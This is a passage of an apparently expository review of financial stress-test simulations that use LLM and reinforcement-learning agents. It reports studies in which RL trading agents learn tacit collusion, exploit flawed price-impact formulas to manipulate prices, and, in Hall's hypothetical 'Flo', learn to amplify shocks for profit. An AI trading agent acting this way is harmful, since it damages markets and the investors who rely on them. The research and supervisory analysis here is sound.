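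A simulation program also can't always read the AI model's answers. *Stablecoin Design with Adversarial-Robust Multi-Agent Systems via Trust-Weighted Signal Aggregation* (You, Kuehlkamp and Joshi, 2026) simulates crises in a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency meant to keep a fixed value. In a small trial with the model DeepSeek V3, the program could read 98 per cent of the replies. In a run with 12 agents and 100 steps, a 2 per cent failure rate would mean 24 unreadable decisions. The software tries again up to three times when a reply can't be read. A program that instead recorded each failure as "hold" would make the market look calmer than the model's actual answers would.

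### Menus, probabilities and memory

The loosest interface lets agents negotiate in free text. In *TraderTalk* (Vidler and Walsh, 2024), GPT-4o mini played two dealers in British government bonds, one with £10 million of bonds to sell and the other needing to buy the same amount. The researchers then analysed each conversation to see whether the dealers had traded. Both wanted to trade in 58 per cent of 300 runs, but only 5.7 per cent of runs ended in a trade. Vidler and Walsh consider the low trading rate realistic because fewer than 5 per cent of orders on American stock exchanges lead to trades. A simpler explanation is that the model lost track of the task, since it identified both dealers' starting positions correctly in only about 2 per cent of cases. Newer models would probably do better, but someone would still have to interpret the text to decide what the agents had agreed.

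A fixed menu of actions avoids this. The depositors in Rajan and Ruaño's model can either withdraw or stay, and they may also write a post for others to read. But a menu, like a handwritten rule, limits the agent to actions the modeller included. If Bank B's menu offers only "hold" and "sell", the bank cannot try to borrow against its bonds, which many fund managers in the Bank of England's exercise expected to do.

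A modeller can also have the agent report a probability for each action instead of picking one. Fu and colleagues do this, and their program then draws the action at random. This makes the answers easier to parse and shows fear building up before anyone withdraws. It can also change the outcome. If each of 15 depositors reports a 10 per cent chance of withdrawing, at least one will withdraw in the first round 79 per cent of the time. If the program asked for a decision instead, every depositor might choose the likelier action and stay, and no run would start.

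*Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) reports a similar contrast using data on real job applicants. The applicants chose between an ordinary office job and a more flexible one at various wage gaps. As the gap widened, people switched gradually, while the LLMs tended to switch all at once. The paper also tests decision models, a new kind of AI model that assigns a probability to every option on a list instead of writing text. The four strongest reproduced the gradual shift better than any LLM. In a set of economic games, however, the LLMs were better at giving typical human answers.

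When an AI agent stands in for a person, there is a good case for having it give probabilities rather than a single choice, because a population that switches all at once will produce fire sales that real people would not. When the agent is a replica of a software product, its interface should match the product's. Software that moves money sends one instruction, and if a thousand copies would all switch at the same price, the simulation needs to reproduce that.

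The modeller also has to decide what the agent remembers. Between rounds, an LLM keeps only what the scaffold puts back into its prompt. *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models* (Hashimoto, Takayanagi and colleagues, 2025) includes the agent's whole trading history, so the prompt grows with every trade. *MarketSim*, an anonymous draft from 2026, gives simulated fund managers short-term notes on news and prices, which the system periodically condenses into long-term memory. Condensing saves space but may drop a detail that matters later, such as which lender refused a loan last week.

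### Dividing the work between rules and the model

Hashimoto and colleagues use a hybrid agent. The LLM decides whether to buy or sell, a formula from an older trading model sets the price, and the order size is fixed. They limited the LLM's role because LLMs were unreliable with numbers. That reason is weaker today, since they used Llama 3.1 8B, which was a small model even then. The fixed order size also prevents an agent from selling its whole portfolio at once. If the LLM decided only whether Bank B sells, and the old leverage rule set the amount, only "hold" and "sell 19" would remain in the table above.

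Some of an agent's behaviour can also come from its prompt. Hashimoto and colleagues take the agents' balanced portfolios as a sign of plausible behaviour, but they instructed the agents in the prompt to keep their portfolios balanced.

*MarketSim* combines a slow LLM fund manager with fast rule-based traders. The manager reads the news, sets a guide price and assigns weights to several trading strategies. The traders then pick strategies at random in proportion to those weights and trade much faster than an LLM could. This arrangement resembles a real investment firm, but if prices collapse between two of the manager's decisions, the traders carry on under the old guidance. The simulated crash therefore depends partly on when the model lets the manager make decisions.

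A hybrid of an LLM and fixed rules may also be the most realistic model of a bank that lets an LLM trade, since such a bank would probably set hard limits on the LLM, such as a cap on daily sales. The simulation should include these limits because they are most likely to bind in a crisis.

### Surrogates and the cost of running an LLM

You and colleagues report that a stress simulation with 12 LLM agents over 100 steps, or 1,200 decisions, takes 45 to 90 seconds, compared with milliseconds for a conventional model that draws shocks at random. For their 1,200 main runs, they used "mock agents", rules meant to imitate the LLM at a thousandth of the cost, so their results on how to stabilise the currency depend on those rules. They estimate that 1,200 runs with a real LLM would cost $2 to $5, but this looks far too low. At their quoted price, $5 buys about 13 tokens (words or pieces of words)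 per decision, which is not enough for even a short prompt.

Saxena and colleagues give more useful figures for a simulation of 10,000 agents over 50 periods, with ten requests running at a time. The cheaper LLMs would take more than a day and cost $25 to $70, while the more expensive ones would take one to four days and cost $400 to $600. A central bank could afford one such simulation, but ten scenarios with a hundred repeats each would cost $25,000 to $70,000 with the cheaper models and at least $400,000 with the others. Changing an assumption would mean paying for the runs again. The cheapest of the strong decision models would cost $3 to $9 per simulation. They could be used for stand-ins, but not for a replica of a system that runs on a particular LLM.

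Modellers therefore turn to surrogates, which are cheap rules or statistical models fitted to an AI agent's choices and run in its place. A surrogate for Bank B might calculate the probability of selling as

*P*(sell) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b*₀ + *b*₁ × price fall + *b*₂ × leverage))

The modeller would ask the LLM for decisions at many combinations of price fall and leverage, then choose the three *b* values that best fit the answers. In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) does this for several published LLM simulations, using formulas with 2 to 12 parameters. For EconAgent, a simulated economy, 6,000 household decisions from DeepSeek cost $0.67, and the rest of the work ran on a laptop. Surrogates also make results easier to reproduce. *Staged Semantic Distillation* (2026) lists irreproducible runs among the drawbacks of LLM agents.

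Itkin's work is most useful for showing when a surrogate fails. His simplest surrogate treats the population as copies of one average agent. When all agents respond to the same number, such as the inflation rate, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of agents. But some error remains for any *N* when each community has its own news. Fitting an average agent for each community removes much of this error.

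Applying a threshold to the average loss can also give the wrong total sales. Suppose funds sell everything once they have lost more than 8 per cent, and half have lost 2 per cent and half 12 per cent. The average loss is 7 per cent, so a fund with the average loss sells nothing, but half of the funds sell everything. In general, the average response to different losses is not the response to the average loss, unless the response is a straight line. In Itkin's test of DeepSeek's decisions about whether to work, where the response was strongly curved, this error stayed at about 0.018 whether there were 100 agents or 3,200.

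A surrogate can also copy individual behaviour well and still miss the extreme price moves that matter most in a stress test. Itkin fitted a simple trader to decisions by DeepSeek and GPT-4o for TwinMarket, an LLM stock market simulation that produces large price jumps. The surrogate followed trends and copied other traders, as the LLMs did, but in a basic simulated market the large jumps disappeared. They returned when Itkin made prices respond more strongly to trades, a property of the market that questioning the LLMs could not have revealed.

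Other ways of reducing LLM calls have similar drawbacks. Some simulations ask the LLM once for each type of person and apply the answer to everyone of that type, which *GenWorld* (2026) warns can erase individual differences and make agents less adaptable. According to *APS* (2026), moving a learned surrogate to a new LLM, prompt format or population generally requires collecting new answers and retraining it. A supervisor studying replicas would have to do this whenever a widely used product changed its LLM.

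The formula for Bank B has no input for a rumour, and it may be wrong about price falls larger than any in its training data. One remedy is to use the surrogate only for routine decisions. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) describes a system that can send each decision to a full LLM, a surrogate or a table of stored answers. In a stress test, the modeller could switch from the surrogate to the LLM once prices fell further than they did in the training data. The modeller could also have the LLM redo a sample of the surrogate's crisis decisions and count how often the two differ.

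## Agents trained by reinforcement learning

An RL agent's state is what it observes, and its policy is the decision rule it learns. For a simulated bank, the state might be its leverage and the latest change in bond prices, and the actions might be to hold or to sell.

### One update of a Q-table

Q-learning, a simple and widely studied form of RL, stores what the agent has learned in a table with a row for each state and a column for each action. The entry Q(*s*,*a*) estimates the total future reward from taking action *a* in state *s* and choosing the best-looking actions after that. After every step, the program updates one entry:

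Q(*s*,*a*) ← (1 − α) × Q(*s*,*a*) + α × [*r* + γ × max Q(*s*′,*a*′)]

Here *r* is the reward the agent has just received, *s*′ is the state it has moved to, and the maximum is the value of the best action there. The learning rate α sets how far one new experience moves the old estimate, and γ discounts later rewards.

Suppose a bank is in the state "prices falling, leverage high". Its table values holding at 2.05 and selling at 2.00, so it would normally hold, but this time it sells as a random experiment. It loses 1 on the sale and moves to the state "prices falling, leverage normal", where the best action is worth 4. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.95, the new value of selling is

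0.9 × 2.00 + 0.1 × (−1 + 0.95 × 4) = 1.80 + 0.28 = 2.08

Selling now ranks above holding, so the bank will usually sell the next time it is in this state, even though the sale lost money. It would not have learned this without the random experiment. Training usually starts with many such experiments and gradually reduces them. Several of the stranger results in finance arise because an agent stopped trying an action too soon.

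A table of action values works only when there are few states, so modellers sort continuous quantities such as leverage into bands. For larger problems, a deep Q-network replaces the table with a neural network. Another method, REINFORCE, raises the probability of actions that led to better-than-usual rewards, without estimating action values.

### Several learners in one market

Q-learning assumes that the same action in the same state has the same consequences on average. This assumption fails when other agents are also learning. For example, Bank B may learn to hold because holding is safe while Bank A also holds. If Bank A then learns by experimenting to sell early, Bank B's table is out of date, and by the time Bank B has relearned, Bank A may have changed again. Researchers usually let each agent treat the others as part of its surroundings and train until behaviour settles, although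 it is not guaranteed to settle.

The behaviour agents settle into may not be the only possible outcome either. If each bank expects the other to hold, holding may be best for both, but if each expects the other to sell, it may be best to sell first. *Ex Machina*, an ECB working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, studies a similar choice with 30 Q-learning investors in a fund. An investor who redeems receives 1. One who stays receives up to 2θ, where θ is the strength of the fund's investments, but less as others leave, because the fund must sell 1.25 of assets for every 1 it pays out. In theory, everyone should redeem when θ is below 0.5 and stay when it is above 0.77. In between, a full run and no run are both stable.

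The Q-learners always settled on the same threshold, redeeming below about 0.56 and staying invested above it. Anand and colleagues point out that this is the right threshold for an investor who expects all the others to choose between redeeming and staying with equal probability. The others do roughly that early in training, when most actions are random. The threshold may therefore depend as much on how the investors learned as on the fund itself.

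Other experiments give less consistent results. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, used RL to train a small language model to set prices against a rival that kept undercutting it. They repeated the training nine times, changing only the random seed, and then paired each trained model with a copy of itself. In four of the nine pairs, the copy's response made a 10 per cent price cut unprofitable. Training a stress test's agents once and running a thousand simulations with them would miss this variation, so the modeller has to repeat the training as well as the simulation.

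### Firms that learn to set prices

*Simulating the Economic Impact of Rationality through Reinforcement Learning and Agent-Based Modelling* (Brusatin, Padoan and colleagues, 2024) describes the Bank of Italy economists' model mentioned earlier. The model adds Q-learning firms to an existing simulated economy with 1,000 workers, one bank, 20 firms that make machinery and 100 that make consumer goods. Between one and 20 of the consumer-goods firms use Q-learning, and the rest follow a handwritten rule that nudges prices towards the market average and output towards demand.

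An RL firm observes how its price compares with the average and how its output compares with demand, then chooses percentage changes in its price and output. Its reward is its profit after inflation, or −100 if it goes bankrupt. Training lasts 100 episodes of 5,000 steps. Every action is random in the first episode, and the share of random actions then falls by a tenth per episode until it reaches 1 per cent.

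The RL firms learned three strategies. When each shopper compared only two firms, a lone RL firm produced very little and charged extremely high prices, because some customers would find nothing cheaper. When shoppers compared five, it priced just below its competitors and sold far more than they did, a strategy Brusatin and colleagues call dumping. When three or more RL firms shared one Q-table, dumping was no longer profitable, and they produced a moderate amount and charged roughly the market price.

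Giving each firm its own table changed the result. All firms in a group of three could then keep dumping, while larger groups split between dumping and following the market. In groups of 15 or more, a few firms also charged very high prices. Average profits were higher than with a shared table, although the firms could not communicate.

Total output was always higher with RL firms than without them, but its stability depended on their strategy. Dumping drove handwritten firms into bankruptcy and made output more volatile, while RL firms that charged the market price made it steadier. Whether RL firms shared one table or used separate ones therefore affected the stability of the simulated economy. In a real market, this choice corresponds to whether firms buy the same software or train their own, which a supervisor would need to find out.

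Brusatin and colleagues call their agents "fully rational", but that description is too strong because each firm sees only two numbers and cannot choose how much to borrow or invest. The experiment is also more about competition between shops and factories than about finance. It has only one bank, so it cannot show how learned behaviour spreads losses between lenders.

### Payments and automated markets

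The Bank of Canada has applied RL to a narrower problem, how banks manage the cash they need to make large payments to one another. Castro, Desai and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating Policy Functions in Payments Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, trained two simulated banks to choose how much cash to set aside in the morning and how quickly to send payments during the day. The banks have to weigh the cost of setting cash aside against the costs of late payments and emergency borrowing from the central bank.

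A bank that has to pay out 100 and expects to receive 60 from another bank could set aside the full 100. It could also set aside 40 and wait for the other bank's money, but if both banks wait, neither gets paid. In a simple version of this problem, where the researchers could calculate the best policy, the agents learned it. In more complicated versions, the agents learned to cut their costs, but the researchers had no exact answer to compare with the results. Knowing the best policy in the simple case makes this test more convincing than most, because researchers can tell a failure of training from a surprising but correct result. The test doesn't show that the policy would work on a day when a large bank suddenly stopped paying.

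*Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues, 2026) compared traders with three different rewards, using hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies (AAVE, ETC and SUI) from March 2024 to February 2026. Each trader could be uninvested, half invested or fully invested. The "rational" trader's reward was profit relative to risk, with extra penalties for volatility and frequent trading. The "manipulator" earned a bonus for trading a lot, and the "herd-follower" earned one for holding a coin whose price had been rising.

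The herd-followers had the most frequent periods of stress, but these were short, while the manipulators had the fewest and longest. Rational traders had the steadiest returns relative to risk. On two of the three coins, a rational trader trained with REINFORCE learned to hold nothing, which avoids penalties for risk, but Aldridge and colleagues reasonably treat this as a failure of training. The rational traders that did trade had the highest baseline volatility.

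"Stress" here means hours in which the trader's own strategy lost more than 2 per cent. The traders could not move prices and did not interact, so the experiment does not show that herd-followers cause frequent market stress. The findings also come from one training run per set-up and from reading the graphs by eye. The basic reward shared by all three traders included a penalty for holding coins during a market crash, so any selling in a crash was partly a result of the researchers' design.

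*Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, 2026), the theory companion, does include feedback from trades to prices. Aldridge finds that a market dominated by herd-followers and one dominated by arbitrageurs (traders who profit from mispricing) can have identical return distributions and trading volumes, yet differ greatly in how long periods of stress last. A supervisor who watched only volatility and volume could not distinguish these markets, but the order in which gains and losses arrive would reveal the difference.

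### Profits without an agreement

The best-known result on RL traders comes from *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025). Its Q-learning traders earned more than they should have under competition, even though they did not communicate and were not told to cooperate.

The experiment extends Albert Kyle's standard 1985 model of trading on private information. A few informed traders know what an asset is worth. Other people trade for unrelated reasons, and their orders are random. A market maker sees only the total of all orders and raises the price when there is more buying than selling. An informed trader who buys more profits on more units but also pushes the price up, which reduces the profit on each unit.

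Tran and Yu use a version with two informed traders that is easy to work through. Suppose the asset is worth 1 more than its starting price, and each unit of net buying raises the price by 0.47. Leaving out the noise, the outcomes are:

| What the two traders buy | Rise in price | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both compete: 0.71 each | 0.67 | 0.24 each |
| Both hold back: 0.53 each | 0.50 | 0.27 each |
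| One cheats: 0.80 against 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.30 for the cheat, 0.20 for the other |

Both traders earn more when they both trade less, but each could earn still more by trading more while the other holds back. Their restraint also makes the price less informative to the public, because it moves only half of the way to the asset's true value instead of two-thirds.

In the simulations by Dou and colleagues, traders came to hold back in two ways. When there was little noise, they learned price-trigger strategies, in which a trader holds back until a price move suggests that another trader has cheated, then trades aggressively. The threat makes cheating unprofitable. When there was a lot of noise, the traders could not detect cheating, and they held back because of a flaw in learning. Large orders sometimes lost a lot of money by chance. The trader then lowered the value of large orders in its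 Q-table and stopped placing them before it could learn that they are profitable on average. Goldstein (2026), in slides for an ECB forum, calls the two mechanisms "artificial intelligence" and "artificial stupidity". Both make the market less liquid and its prices less informative.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because the Wharton paper itself says there is no agreement, communication or intent. That matters a great deal in court, but a stress test examines how the traders would react to a change, so the distinction between the two mechanisms is more useful than the legal one. A rule that made punishment harder might break up a trigger strategy, but it would not affect traders who have wrongly learned to avoid large orders.

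Tran and Yu tested directly whether traders punish cheating. They copied a running market, forced one trader in the copy to cheat for a single period, and compared its rival's behaviour in the two markets. Their Q-learning traders had moved 86 per cent of the way from competition to a cartel, but the rival did not react at all, and cheating was profitable. Traders that considered only the current period competed even less, although later punishment could not deter them. With a tenth of the noise, the rival did react, but too weakly to make cheating unprofitable. In a separate price-setting game, Q-learners did punish price cuts effectively.

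These results support the "artificial stupidity" half of the finding by Dou and colleagues but only weakly support the other half, at least in this simpler market. Two markets can look the same in normal times but respond differently to a shock, and supervisors can test for this with little effort by forcing one agent to do something unusual.

### Trading agents that profit from stress

In his speech *Monsters in the deep?*, Jonathan Hall (2024) described a more alarming possibility involving two hypothetical trading agents built on neural networks. Hall was an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system. One agent, "Val", trades on what assets are worth. It makes prices more accurate in good times, but it may fail abruptly when conditions change, and many firms may end up with similar versions of it.

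"Flo" predicts other traders' next moves, including forced sales by those who have hit a limit. A sudden shift in supply and demand hurts Val, but Flo can make money from it. Hall argued that if Flo's only goal is profit, it may learn to make such shifts bigger or more likely. This tendency would not be visible on a normal day and might appear only when a shock hit.

The earlier fire-sale example shows where the profit would come from. Before any shock, two banks each hold assets of 100 and keep them at 20 times equity, and each unit sold lowers the price by 0.01 per cent. A trader borrows 50 units of the bond and sells them, which lowers the price by 0.5 per cent. Each bank now has to sell 9.5 units, which lowers the price again and forces further sales. In total, the banks' sales add about 0.29 per cent to the fall. The trader then buys back its 50 units in one order, before the banks can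 respond. The effects of its own selling and buying cancel out, so its profit is the extra 0.29 per cent on 50 units, or about 0.14. Without forced sellers, it would have made nothing. An RL agent could discover this profit without knowing about the banks' leverage limit, simply by trying a large sale and finding that it made money.

Dou and Goldstein's later work gives this argument some experimental support. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) simulates a market with a few large informed speculators, trend-following investors who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall, and arbitrageurs with limited money to correct mispricing. The speculators are RL agents with an added planning module, so they consider how today's trades will change the market they face later. They learned to buy together and create a bubble, then sell together at the expense of the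 trend-following investors. They also did the reverse, pushing prices too low first.

Collusion to inflate a bubble is harder to sustain than ordinary collusion. Once the bubble is large, each speculator is tempted to sell before the others. If no bubble has formed, the others can do little to punish a speculator who failed to help. The agents nevertheless coordinated without communicating, using linked price triggers. They converged on these destabilising strategies when trend-following was strong. A supervisor would therefore most need to know how strong trend-following is in a particular real market, which cannot be learned from the simulation.

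Real firms may not use agents like these. Goldstein argues that experiments with AI traders raise fewer doubts about external validity than laboratory experiments with people, because the experiments can test the algorithms themselves. This is true only if firms deploy similar algorithms. Anand and colleagues say that algorithmic traders already use Q-learning widely. Hall cited a survey of trading firms by the Dutch regulator, in which most models were simple statistical ones and RL was only a promising idea for the future. That survey is more than two years old, and firms keep their trading systems largely secret.

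Hall said he was describing a future risk, not current behaviour. His proposals included training trading agents to respect the regulator's rule book, keeping limits and a kill switch under human control, and adopting a different kind of stress test. The test would search for conditions in which a firm's trading agent starts to amplify a shock, as well as checking whether the firm stays solvent, and firms would repeat it as the agent learned. A fixed scenario could easily miss the few conditions in which selling into a crash is profitable.

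### Whether retraining answers the Lucas critique

Behavioural rules stop holding when policy changes. RL appears to solve this problem because the agent can work out a new rule. In the study by Brusatin and colleagues, a firm that had charged very high prices switched to undercutting its rivals when shoppers began to compare more prices. A firm with a handwritten rule would have kept following it.

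However, Brusatin and colleagues trained their firms separately for each market they studied. Once training stops, the policy is as fixed as a handwritten one and may be worse. When Tran and Yu trained a small language model against copies of itself, it learned to charge its cost plus half a unit, which was close to the competitive price. They then multiplied all costs and prices by ten, as if the country had changed its currency. The model still added half a unit, when it should have added about five. A modeller who assumed it had learned a general rule for competitive pricing would have mispredicted its prices in the new market.

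Retraining the agents after every rule change avoids this error but creates another, because the results then show how agents behave after half a million steps of adapting to the new rule. A bank in a crisis meets a new emergency measure once, and its first reaction may decide whether the measure works. A supervisor would want to see how both the original and the retrained agents behave under the new rule, since the bank's real response probably lies between the two.

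Retraining also leaves the reward unchanged. Suppose a simulated bank loses 10 points whenever it dips into its capital buffer, because the modeller thinks this would alarm investors. The supervisor then announces that banks may use their buffers. The right penalty may now be 2 if investors believe the announcement, but it may still be 10 if they don't. Retraining with the wrong penalty optimises the bank's behaviour for the wrong objective. The Lucas critique now applies to the reward instead of the decision rule. This is often an improvement, because a bank's wish to make money and stay open is more stable than its trading habits, but the modeller still needs evidence about what banks want.

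An agent can learn behaviour the modeller did not intend, even from a sensible reward. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (2026) describes how researchers changed the rewards of simulated market makers, which quote prices at which others can buy and sell. Some penalised the agent for holding a large stock of assets. Others reduced the reward for gains on that stock, so that the agent earned its money from serving customers rather than from speculating. Each version may be reasonable, but the resulting market makers could behave differently in a crash.

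The simulator can also contain profits that do not exist in reality. For example, a modeller might assume that an order of *n* units moves the price permanently by √*n*. If an agent buys ten units one at a time, starting at a price of 100, each purchase raises the price by 1, and the agent pays 105.5 on average. It then sells all ten in one order, which lowers the price by only 3.2, to 106.8, so the agent makes about 13 from its own trades alone. If each unit moved the price by 1 regardless of order size, the same trades would lose 55. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) shows that learning algorithms can exploit such features of how trades move prices, and warns that a badly chosen reward could accidentally lead real trading agents to manipulate prices. A simulated agent that manipulates prices may therefore have found a danger in the market or a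 mistake in the modeller's formula. The modeller should check the formula against data on real trades before drawing any conclusion about the agent.

### Rare crises

Stress tests examine rare events, but agents trained by reinforcement learning learn through trial and error, which needs repetition. Suppose a crisis state occurs on one simulated day in 10,000 and training lasts 100,000 days. The agent meets the crisis about ten times, so with three possible actions it tries each about three times. At a learning rate of 0.1, three tries move the estimate of an action's value only 27 per cent of the way from its starting value to the right one (1 − 0.9³ = 0.27). The agent's behaviour in the crisis then depends mostly on the arbitrary starting values the modeller chose.

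More frequent bad events can cause the opposite error. Anand and colleagues ran a version of their fund experiment in which the investments pay off with probability θ, and an investor who stays gets nothing if the investments fail. The average return is the same as before, so in theory investors should behave the same way. But the Q-learners redeemed far more often, even from strong funds that no investor should have left.

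If a fund has a 90 per cent chance of paying off, an investor who stays receives 1.31 nine times out of ten, or 1.18 on average, even if the other 29 investors who can redeem early all do so. Redeeming pays 1. But two defaults in a row reduce a correct estimate of 1.18 to 1.18 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.95, so the investor now prefers to redeem. It can discover its mistake only by staying as a random experiment, which it does less often as training goes on. Anand and colleagues call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided cold ones too. The same flaw made the traders of Dou and colleagues give up large orders, although in that case it raised everyone's profits instead of lowering them.

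How to treat such a run depends on the agent's role. If the agent represents an investor who pursues returns competently, the run is an error and the modeller should fix the training. If it replicates software that an investment firm trained the same way, the run may be the most important result of the test.

An obvious remedy is to give agents more practice in crises by starting some training episodes in the middle of one, while leaving the chance of entering a crisis unchanged. Making crises more frequent throughout the simulation would teach a bank to expect them too often and be too cautious in calm periods. Tran and Yu tried something similar with agents that hardly ever started a price war on their own, even though it would have deterred a cheating rival. When the researchers forced price wars into training, the agents learned to use them, but in three of four runs they did so only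 in situations like the ones where the researchers had forced them. A bank trained on a replay of the 2022 gilt crisis might likewise handle another gilt crisis well but have no useful response to a run on its deposits.

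## Language models as stand-ins for people

Most depositors have never lived through a bank run, so when one starts they rely on a rumour, a friend's decision or a text message from the bank. A reinforcement-learning agent needs a numerical reward and training on many simulated crises to act sensibly in one. An LLM is an attractive stand-in for a person because it can read the text message and respond without that training.

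The case for using language models as stand-ins for people rests on three partly true claims: the models have learned human behaviour from text, they respond to context that fixed rules leave out, and researchers can check their choices against those of people in laboratory experiments.

### Human behaviour learned from text

Economists have long reasoned with *homo economicus*, an imaginary person who always makes the best choice available. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, propose *homo silicus*, a language model that researchers give money, information and preferences, then place in an economic situation. They argue that the training text includes a great many people's explanations of what they buy, how they bargain and how many hours they work, along with most published social science. Developers also train the models to respond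 much as a person would.

One of their tests repeats a 1986 survey question about a hardware shop that raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a storm. About 82 per cent of the people surveyed called this unfair. GPT-4 agents prompted with left-wing views always agreed that it was unfair, while conservative and libertarian agents were more tolerant. Larger price rises generally drew more disapproval.

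However, a model that has read the 1986 study may repeat its result without being able to predict a new one. Horton and colleagues translated the question into ten languages and replaced the shovels with bread or sunscreen, and the pattern held. The answer therefore does not depend on the original wording, but a bakery raising prices before a holiday is much the same situation, so the test does not show that the model can predict a new result. Models also learn from what people write about money, and someone who writes that they would never panic may still join a bank run.

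Horton and colleagues consider such simulations closer to economic theory than to data, and say the results still need to be confirmed with real people. They have an incentive to be more enthusiastic, since all three have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, which provides software for these simulations, and Horton advises Anthropic.

EconAgent (2024) used language models as the households in a simulated economy. Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025) note in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* that it reproduced the tendency of unemployment to rise when output falls. But according to *TwinMarket* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), EconAgent's 100 agents do not interact. Panic therefore could not spread from one household to another.

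### Context that fixed rules ignore

*Bank Run, Interrupted* (Kazinnik, 2024) used an LLM to simulate a survey of depositors of different ages, incomes and education levels. In the later, published version, the simulated depositors read a viral post urging people to withdraw their money, and some then saw a message from their bank. Personal messages with strong reassurances substantially reduced the share who intended to withdraw. A modeler writing depositors' rules by hand could include this effect only if its size were already known.

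LLM agents can also respond to news. In March 2022, the price of nickel rose from about $29,000 to over $100,000 a tonne in two days, while the Chinese producer Tsingshan had bet heavily that it would fall. In *Advanced simulation paradigm of human behaviour unveils complex financial systemic projection*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave LLM agents the roles of the main firms and investors and fed them the news. Across three runs, the simulated price increase differed from the real one by 13 per cent on average. A forecasting model given only past prices predicted an ordinary day. The result is impressive, but three runs of one famous event are weak evidence, and the language model may have been trained on accounts of the outcome.

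An LLM also responds to hints about the answer in its prompt. Rajan and Ruaño's published prompt for simulated depositors states that they are more likely to withdraw if many neighbours express worry or if many people withdrew in the last round. When these depositors follow their neighbours, the LLM may just be following a behavioural rule that the modeller wrote in English instead of code.

### Checks against the laboratory

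Bank runs and crashes are rare, but economists have staged small ones with paid volunteers, and researchers can give an LLM almost the same instructions. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to repeat an experiment in which six people forecast a price for 50 rounds. In one version, higher forecasts raise the price, as when investors buy shares they expect to rise. In the other, higher forecasts lower it, as when farmers who expect a good price plant more. The models reproduced the main human pattern, in which prices settle quickly when higher forecasts lower the price and slowly when they raise it.

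Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues tried nine combinations of memory length and random variation with each model. The agents matched the human volunteers best when the agents could see their own reasoning from at least three earlier rounds and random variation was set high. Researchers who choose settings to match one experiment still need to test them on another. Volunteers who stand to lose a few dollars may also behave differently from people who stand to lose their savings.

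*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) distinguishes two ways of using human data. A researcher can adjust the prompt or retrain the model until its answers look human, which is useful for exploring ideas but gives no statistical guarantee. The researcher can also collect some human answers and use them to correct the simulated ones. Suppose 50 per cent of LLM depositors withdraw after reading an email from the bank, but only 35 per cent of people do. The researcher could then subtract 15 percentage points from the LLM's withdrawal rate for a similar email that no person has seen. This works if the LLM makes the same error on both emails.

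Kazinnik's published study corrects the LLM with human data in this way, but with a more elaborate formula. According to its *Online Appendix*, 1,200 Americans answered the survey in March 2025, each seeing one of eight versions. Some groups were hard to check. For example, people who had not finished high school were a quarter of the simulated respondents but only 1 per cent of the human sample. The human answers also showed only what people said they would do, because nobody had to move money.

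### A bank run with LLM depositors

Rajan and Ruaño's model uses language models as stand-ins for people in something close to a stress test. It has three banks, based on Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), First Republic and a safer regional bank, with 50 depositors each. The real SVB failed on 10 March 2023 and First Republic on 1 May.

Each simulated bank pays withdrawals from its cash first and then by selling long-term assets at a discount. SVB raises 85 cents for each dollar of assets it sells. If it has deposits of 100 and cash of 7.5, and customers withdraw 10, it pays out all its cash and sells 2.5/0.85 = 2.9 of assets to raise the rest. A bank can pay out at most 10 per cent of its original deposits per round, and the program drops requests above that limit. A bank fails if it cannot pay. The authorities also seize it once total withdrawals pass a threshold, which is 25 per cent of deposits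 for SVB, 35 per cent for First Republic and 40 per cent for the regional bank.

Depositors can see a score for their bank's risk of default. If *w* is the share of depositors who withdraw in a round, then

new score = old score + 0.15 × *w* − 0.01 × (1 − *w*)

SVB's score starts at 0.05. If a fifth of its depositors withdraw, the score rises to 0.05 + 0.03 − 0.008 = 0.072, which gives the others a reason to withdraw too. Without random shocks, the score rises whenever more than 6.25 per cent of depositors withdraw in a round.

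Deposit insurance covers only some depositors. In their social network, a few people are linked to many others, and some links join customers of different banks. Each round, GPT-4.1 mini receives one depositor's profile, the bank's figures, and the last round's withdrawals and neighbours' posts, then chooses whether to withdraw. The program treats an invalid answer as "stay".

Rajan and Ruaño checked the LLM against a laboratory experiment in which participants chose between a fragile bank with a higher return and a safer bank with a lower one, then decided whether to withdraw early. As the researchers made the banks more vulnerable, the LLM chose the safer bank more often, as people did, and early withdrawals rose mainly at the highest level of vulnerability. But the LLM's choices varied less than people's, and adding examples to the prompt made them match people's choices less closely.

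The comparison covers only the first round, while the simulation lasts for 50, and people learn as they go. *Bank choice, bank runs, and coordination in the presence of two banks*, another account of a two-bank experiment, reports that most groups quickly settled into a stable pattern and only those with the most vulnerable banks consistently failed to coordinate. The laboratory test also used a different prompt, which left out the simulation's advice about worried neighbours. The test is therefore stronger evidence of the LLM's general grasp of bank runs than of how realistic these simulated depositors are.

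### The replay of 2023 and the tipping point

In the single full LLM run that Rajan and Ruaño report in detail, SVB failed after losing 30 per cent of its deposits and First Republic after losing 40 per cent. The regional bank lost 6 per cent and survived. Uninsured depositors withdrew at a rate of 81 per cent, compared with 34.5 per cent for insured ones.

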